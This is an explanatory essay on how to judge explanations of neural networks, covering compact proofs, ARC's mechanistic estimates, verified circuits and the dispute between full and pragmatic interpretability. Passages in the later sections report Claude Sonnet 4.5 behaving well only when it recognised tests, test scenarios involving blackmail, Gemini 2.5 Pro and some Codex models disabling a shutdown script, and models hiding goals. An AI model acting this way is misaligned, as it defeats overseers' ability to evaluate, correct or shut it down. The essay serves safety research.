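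In these small networks, the test reflected the quality of the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely. The researchers also couldn't find a shorter way to check the copying step, apparently because they didn't understand how the network's weights carry it out.

A proof of this kind covers every input, so it accounts for rare failures that a comparison on a sample can miss. It also rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the network's mechanism. A one-line program that returns the largest number would agree with these networks 99.92% of the time, but it provides no shortcut for proving anything about their weights. A faithful copy would show which inputs the network gets wrong, but a bound of 95.3% doesn't. The method also needs a definition of the right answer, which is easy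 to give for the largest of four numbers and hard for most of what a language model does.

### Rival explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also help compare conflicting explanations. One dispute concerns small networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of them and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

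*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. The method for modular addition is a special case. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiment and concluded instead that each neuron deals with a family of rearrangements (a coset), such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. On this account, the neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined rearrangement belongs to the family. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the family.

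Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts describe single neurons correctly but don't specify precisely how the neurons work together. In their own account, the matrices only permute a small set of vectors. A typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. If a network followed this design exactly, the correct answer would lead by the same margin for every input, so checking one input would be enough.

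To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest possible lead of the right answer in the idealised network, for each pair of inputs.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference.

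If the right answer leads by 5 and the scores can shift that lead by at most 3, the real network must answer correctly. If the scores could shift it by 6, the pair doesn't count, even if the real network answers correctly.

They trained 100 networks. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and gave the exact accuracy, which was 100% on average. A proof based on the coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. This bound was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

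When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not follow their explanation. In some, certain pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs had therefore exposed real gaps in the new explanation. The explanation also solves an older puzzle about why networks learn some matrix representations more often than others of the same size. The more frequently learned ones need fewer neurons, such as 25 instead of 100.

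The 0% for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks. All 100 networks have the pattern the account describes. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. They were also comparing a rival account with their own. So although a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a bad one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof.

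Interventions had the opposite weakness here. The coset account had passed several, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they ran the same interventions on a network for which the account could not be true.

Their method starts with a reconstruction, building a network from the explanation. The proof then bounds how far this copy can differ from the original on any input. Running the copy would be a more lenient test, because the idealised coset network might have agreed with the original on many inputs even though the bound was 0%.

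### Predicting accuracy without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, supported the work on compact proofs but now pursues a less strict standard. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ordinary language. An explanation should let researchers estimate what a network does on average, though the estimate may be wrong. Accepting that risk means they don't have to assume that all errors point the same way.

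The usual way to estimate an average is to run the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls instead for a mechanistic estimate, derived from the network's structure. Suppose a network causes a disaster only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities and get 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities would take about 3 million samples, but seeing the disaster itself would take about 10^18. A rebuilt copy of the network would not help by itself, because someone would still have to run it 10^18 times.

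ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimate has to satisfy

average squared error ≤ (variance of the network's output) / (number of samples)

For a network that is right 95% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to be that accurate without taking longer than 10,000 runs of the network.

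An explanation could pass this test by stating the average, just as a copied file of weights passes every comparison of behaviour. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. An algorithm must be able to use the explanation, but people don't have to be able to read it, and it can be about as long as the network's own list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording, by contrast, wanted an account that a person could hold in mind.

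### Counting surprises

An accurate estimate does not always come from a good explanation, since a long enough calculation can check every case. ARC's second measure, surprise accounting, counts how much coincidence remains in an explanation. It measures surprise in bits, where an event as unlikely as getting heads on *n* coin flips in a row has *n* bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left after the explanation

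For example, suppose a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs outputs "yes" on all 256 input combinations. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 256 bits of surprise. Now suppose someone notices that two parts of the circuit are wired so that the output is always "yes", and that random wiring would do this once in 2^20 times. Given this wiring, the outputs are no longer surprising, so the total falls to the 20 bits of surprise in the wiring itself.

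Some surprise should remain, because training selects unusual weights. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into training it. This number is hard to determine, although it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. It also depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of what to treat as random.

### Explaining networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

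In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* published a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. It reports on three of them:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment | Accuracy of a handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood | 100% |
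| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood | 99% |

With two numbers, *x* and *y*, the smallest network only has to find the smaller one. Its preference between the two positions is

*a* · *x* − *b* · *y*

where *a* and *b* are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two contain the line where *x* equals *y*, so *a* and *b* need to be nearly equal there. They differ by about 1 part in 2^11, which leads to an estimated error rate of

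1 / (2π · 2^11) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation: 14 for checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 for the four easier regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. Training plausibly involved about as much selection, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

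ARC also used this analysis to build a network by hand that is always right. It first stores ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), then uses them to calculate ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*). For the list 3, 5, the first step gives 3 and 0, and the second gives 2 and 0. Because ReLU(*y* − *x*) is positive, the 5 is larger and the answer is the position of the 3.

Checking every region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the surprise would soon exceed the information in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

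For the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out approximately what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises the maximum. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximations are less accurate for more complex neurons. ARC could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. It has challenged others to match sampling on this network, and would consider success a major research breakthrough.

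People who took up the challenge online made some progress. One found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. Neither had turned their finding into the estimate that ARC asked for. The later posts that ARC lists include a public contest on estimating the behaviour of networks with random weights, but no solution for the 432-parameter network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling, but those networks are also untrained.

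The handmade version of the 432-parameter network shows how ARC's test differs from reconstruction. It has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, most of the original's neurons have no known counterpart in it, and it makes about a fifth as many mistakes. It would pass a test of task performance alone, but it can't explain why the original is right 95.3% of the time and not 99%, as ARC's test requires. However, even a good estimate could give the right error rate without identifying the lists on which the original fails.

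### Proving that a program matches a stand-in

ARC's estimates don't produce a readable program. Another project starts with one and asks a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, whether it matches a circuit. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) applies this to circuits from OpenAI's sparse models in four steps:

1. Take a circuit for a task such as closing quotation marks.
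2. Train a tiny network, the stand-in, to match the circuit on every short sequence from a small set of tokens.
3. Search for a short Python program built from simple parts, such as counters and switches.
4. Have the solver either prove that the program and the stand-in always agree on these sequences, or find one on which they differ.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports results for two tasks. For counting brackets, the solver proved the program correct. For quotation marks, the program had agreed with the circuit on all the examples used to develop it, so it would have passed an ordinary comparison on those examples, but the solver found a counterexample. Given an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark, the program chose a double quote, while the circuit and the stand-in both chose a single quote.

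The solver's proof covers only the program and the stand-in. The claim that the stand-in matches the circuit rests on a separate check of every sequence in the chosen set, and the claim that the circuit reflects the full network rests on the pruning that produced the circuit. None of this proves anything about longer sequences or other tokens. The comparison also covers only the choice between two possible answers, so the program could reach the same choice by different steps, as the two XOR formulas do.

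*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that formal methods for checking circuits still work only on small models, because proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers. Somani scaled them to a model the size of GPT-2 small by modifying the model, first removing its layer normalisation. A search then found a circuit for quotation marks that was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and one for brackets that was right on all 512 but needed all 144 attention heads. To get a small and exact circuit for quotation marks, he took two attention heads that the search had selected, used short programs to choose which tokens they read from, and retrained only the weights that carry information through them. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, so he left it out of the final circuit.

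This circuit passes information from the embedding through the first MLP layer and the remaining program to the answer. Somani proved that it chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on each prompt would have shown this too, but he also proved that small disturbances can't change its answers. If the right answer leads by *m*, and the output weights for the two answers differ by a total of *s* (adding up the absolute differences), the answer stays the same as long as no number in the final residual stream changes by as much as

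*m* / *s*

This limit was at least 0.015 for every prompt. There are infinitely many possible disturbances, so no number of test runs could have established it.

The proof applies to the altered model, and Somani does not claim that the original head worked like the program. When he removed both heads from the original model, it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it could also do the task in a way that the verified circuit doesn't describe.

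## Can one understand a network without being able to rebuild it?

Nobody has rebuilt a whole language model from an explanation of how it works. Yet researchers explain some of what these models do, and use what they learn to change the models' behaviour. In late 2025, researchers drew opposite conclusions from this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, while Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that aim in a personal essay.

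### The case for a full account

In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for knowing exactly how a network works. One of his two main reasons is that two models can behave alike even though one is secretly pursuing its own aim, so tests of behaviour may not tell them apart. He compares such tests to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little and can easily give the programmer a wrong picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state and can expose several mistaken assumptions at once.

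His other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works can judge whether it will work on a new system, while someone who found it by trial and error can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao wants explanations to pass two kinds of test. Descriptions of features should be accurate enough that simulated activations can replace the real ones without harming the model. Circuits should be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour under causal scrubbing or a successor to it. He writes that all existing methods get "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of. He doesn't say which measures he means, but causal scrubbing has given much higher scores on small models, so he presumably has harder tests or larger networks in mind. The attempt to run one layer of Pythia on written labels fits his description,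 since the labels barely helped the model.

Gao sees the zeros as room for progress, because the hardest tests give researchers a goal to measure their methods against. But a test that every method fails can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them over time. Gao wants the field to reward papers that tighten the tests, even when their results look no more impressive than earlier ones. He thinks this approach, starting from weight-sparse circuits, could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, though he accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

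### How much a person can know

A commenter on the essay asked what full understanding would mean, and considered it unattainable if it requires a person to answer any question about a model unaided, because a capable model absorbs much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of that in mind. A weaker standard might let the person answer one question at a time and look up whatever is relevant. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to account for the whole model, since something hidden elsewhere in it could make the answer wrong.

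Approximate arguments might still make an answer fairly reliable. The commenter had become less hopeful about them because of self-repair. When researchers disable an important part of a network, other parts can take over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, and this can make the disabled part look unimportant. The commenter also asked why a programme that settles for approximate arguments should still be called ambitious.

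Limited memory is a weaker objection to reconstruction than to human understanding. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but a manufacturer can build another one from the drawings. An explanation of a network could also be far too long to remember and still be good enough to build from. Lillicrap and Kording would not accept something that long as an explanation, because they require it to be compact. If they are right that large networks have no compact description, researchers have to give up either completeness or brevity, and Gao's critics would mostly give up completeness.

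Self-repair is harder to answer. Researchers can look for backups by disabling several parts together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

### Results without reconstruction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach. Besides self-repair, the team cites superposition, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders, and the long conversations and tool use that now shape what AI systems do. It also sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

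The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and tried to make progress by improving reconstruction. New designs reduced the error, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what a given error allowed researchers to do. The team learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built from a few features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

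The team therefore judges research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour gave a rate of 0%, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and calculated

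*v* = activation on the test prompt − activation on the real-user prompt

Anthropic then subtracted *v* from Sonnet's activations during the tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding was useless here. Nobody could rebuild any part of Sonnet from *v*, but it revealed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed.

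Interpreting the 8% still takes some understanding. The vector might carry information about misbehaviour as well as about tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened. Several vectors stopped Sonnet from talking about being tested without making it blackmail anyone in a test scenario, so researchers had to investigate further what each vector changed. They could do this without a full account of Sonnet, but they needed to know more than that the intervention had an effect.

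In another example, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team adds that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

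Reconstruction also has a place in the pragmatic approach. One project the team supervised studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. The researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that their predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They suspected that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had rebuilt part of the difference between the two networks without explaining either as a whole.

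*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that judging interpretability by results on tasks will crowd out understanding. Methods that examine a network's internals require more resources than methods that don't, yet have to beat them on the same tasks, so the research that explains most may not survive. The DeepMind team replies in part that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance by checking a prediction about an intervention's effect. That works for explanations whose predictions researchers can already check. But Gao's second reason concerns systems that don't exist yet, and current tasks can only partly measure whether knowledge will carry over to them.

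### Locating, changing and certifying

Neel Somani, whose proofs covered small circuits for single tasks, proposed another aim in January 2026. He wants networks to be debuggable, which involves three steps:

1. Locate the mechanism behind a fault. A search should look for inputs on which the fault occurs without the mechanism, or the mechanism is active without the fault.
2. Change the mechanism so that the fault disappears, without damaging anything else on a specified set of inputs.
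3. Certify the result by proving a claim about every input in that set, for example that the model never produces a certain token.

Somani doesn't expect anyone to turn a whole language model into one program, or to prove that a model will never do harm. He compares the task to securing a web browser, where engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely, even though nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash. His scheme allows several explanations of the same behaviour, as long as each is exact on its set of inputs.

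This requires more than the pragmatic approach and covers less than Gao's. In the third step, the researcher often does a small-scale reconstruction, writing a short program and proving that part of the network matches it. So far, such proofs cover small or specially altered models, and they need a precisely defined set of inputs. One such set is "all sequences of ten tokens", but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it contains about 10^47 sequences, so the researcher has to prove the match without testing each one. Companies care more about sets like "all requests for help with a crime", which nobody can define that precisely.

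A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might one day explain a model on many small sets of inputs that together cover all the relevant inputs, and still have no single explanation of the model. Somani's approach could succeed then, because a certificate for one set doesn't depend on the others. Gao's hope of learning why a method works and whether it will keep working would be harder to fulfil.

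### Explanations with gaps

Philosophers of science have debated how complete an explanation has to be, mostly with biology and neuroscience in mind. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a strict norm from the philosopher Carl Craver, that a mechanistic explanation should specify all the causally relevant parts and operations, with no gaps or placeholders. By this norm, the account of the indirect-object circuit is incomplete, since it doesn't explain how the induction heads' output comes to signal position.

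Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that gaps in an explanation matter in practice because they can create a false sense of understanding. Researchers often find a component that affects a behaviour without working out what the component does. In one case, researchers traced factual knowledge in a GPT model to its middle MLP layers, but later work showed that finding where a fact is stored doesn't tell you where to edit it.

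A "mechanism sketch", an explanation that deliberately leaves out some structural details, is a less strict counterpart to Craver's norm. Rabiza argues that accounts of neural networks are sketches because they omit the hardware, and that they are detailed enough for most purposes. A sketch can omit the voltages in a processor because the same calculation could run on a different processor, but it shouldn't omit an attention head that changes the answer, because that head is part of the calculation.

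Craver also denies that more detail always makes an explanation better. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, defend a rule that Craver developed with David Kaplan. Under this rule, a model must reveal some of the mechanism inside a system, but not all of it, to explain how the system produces its behaviour. A model that describes only inputs and outputs is a "phenomenal model", which just restates the behaviour.

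The one-line remainder calculation is a phenomenal model of the modular addition network, because it leaves out the sines and cosines the network uses. Someone who knows only that the network places numbers on circles couldn't rebuild it, but has learned something about how it works. By Craver and Kaplan's rule, that person has part of an explanation, while someone who knows only the remainder calculation has none.

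What counts as an explanation also depends on the question. Siegel and Craver give the example of a girl who heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that pattern. The motion of molecules explains it. Similarly, DeepMind's account of the shutdown experiment identifies something in the prompt that affected Gemini's behavior, but it doesn't explain how Gemini weighs two conflicting instructions.

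### Being able to build and knowing why

The reconstruction test measures two abilities together: building a system and explaining why it works. These examples show that a person may have either one without the other.

It is normal to be able to rebuild a neural network without understanding it, since anyone can copy a file of weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers also know the learning rule and every training example, and asks whether they could understand a network without measuring every detail.

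The account of how OpenAI's sparse model counts brackets is too incomplete to build the whole mechanism from, but it correctly predicted some of the model's mistakes. In the theory of discovery that Rabiza uses, researchers take a mechanism apart and work out which part performs which operation. Using what they have learned to build a working model, as the makers of the handmade curve detectors did, is an optional last stage.

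An explanation can be useful even if no one has tried to rebuild the network from it, but trying can reveal how much the explanation leaves out. The standard account of induction heads seemed clear and fairly complete until causal scrubbing exposed its gaps.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer also match the model's over some set of inputs. They want explanations to be "runnable", meaning detailed enough to turn into working code, so their standard comes close to requiring reconstruction. They also require compression that helps people understand, which rules out a copy of the weights.

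Matching every layer isn't quite enough, because the transcoder that skipped a step still matched the output of both layers of its network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere in the paper that an explanation should match the model's causal structure at each stage, a stricter requirement that the transcoder fails. They also argue that an explanation which predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. This argument is reasonable when few explanations could pass these tests, but less convincing for networks in which researchers have found thousands that do.

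People might be unable to follow even a correct explanation. A network could rely on concepts that people can't learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Interpretability can succeed only if few of the important concepts are alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people could understand everything important in such a network, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools, but they offer no argument for this. If they are wrong, a computer might be able to rebuild a network from an explanation that no human understands.

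### What else makes an explanation good

A rebuilt network mainly tests whether an explanation is accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list other qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawing on several traditions in the philosophy of science. They put most weight on three:

- Simplicity, which they measure in several ways, including the length of the explanation and the number of things it assumes.
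- Fruitfulness, or success on data that nobody had seen when they wrote the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that small changes would make the explanation worse.

They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose an explanation scores −20 for log accuracy and has a complexity of 30 bits, for a total of −50. Adding an exception for one awkward case costs 8 bits and raises the log accuracy to −17. The total falls to −55, so the exception isn't worth making. If it had raised the log accuracy to −8, the total would have been −46, and the original explanation would have been too easy to improve.

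By these standards, sparse autoencoders can be ad hoc, because researchers can reduce the error by adding features without reason to think the network uses them. Researchers who study circuits usually explain one task at a time and say little about what different circuits share. They could rebuild ten circuits for ten tasks without noticing that all ten rely on the same induction heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because the method scores explanations on both accuracy and simplicity, though Jaburi also co-wrote one of the papers that developed it.

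The qualities that make an explanation good can conflict. A longer explanation may be more accurate, but the extra length may describe noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

### What different uses require

To fix one fault, a researcher needs to find a cause they can change. For Gemini, a clearer instruction was enough. The researcher also needs to test the repaired model on other tasks, because even a change in the right place can have unexpected effects. If nobody knows why a repair works, this testing is the only protection, and researchers have to repeat it for each new model.

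A partial explanation may also be enough to find a hidden goal, since one well-supported piece of evidence can reveal it. In an experiment that the DeepMind team regards as a good test of understanding, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The colleagues could search a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. The DeepMind team doubts that this would work on a model that developed a hidden goal by itself.

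Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim, and an investigation finds it four times out of five and never raises a false alarm. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

This may be reassuring enough for some decisions. But the four-in-five figure would have to be measured on models with planted aims, and a model that hides its aim well could be much harder to catch.

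Guaranteeing that a model will never do something is the most demanding use of an explanation. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. A rebuilt copy that lacks the fault would agree with it 99.9999% of the time, so a nearly perfect match isn't enough. Researchers may not have to explain every part of the model, but they have to show that the unexplained parts can't produce the behaviour. For example, if the parts they understand always score a forbidden answer at least 5 below some permitted answer, and the rest of the network can reduce that gap by at most 3, the model will never rank the forbidden answer first. Nobody knows how to establish such limits for a large language model on all its inputs. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that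 some people want.
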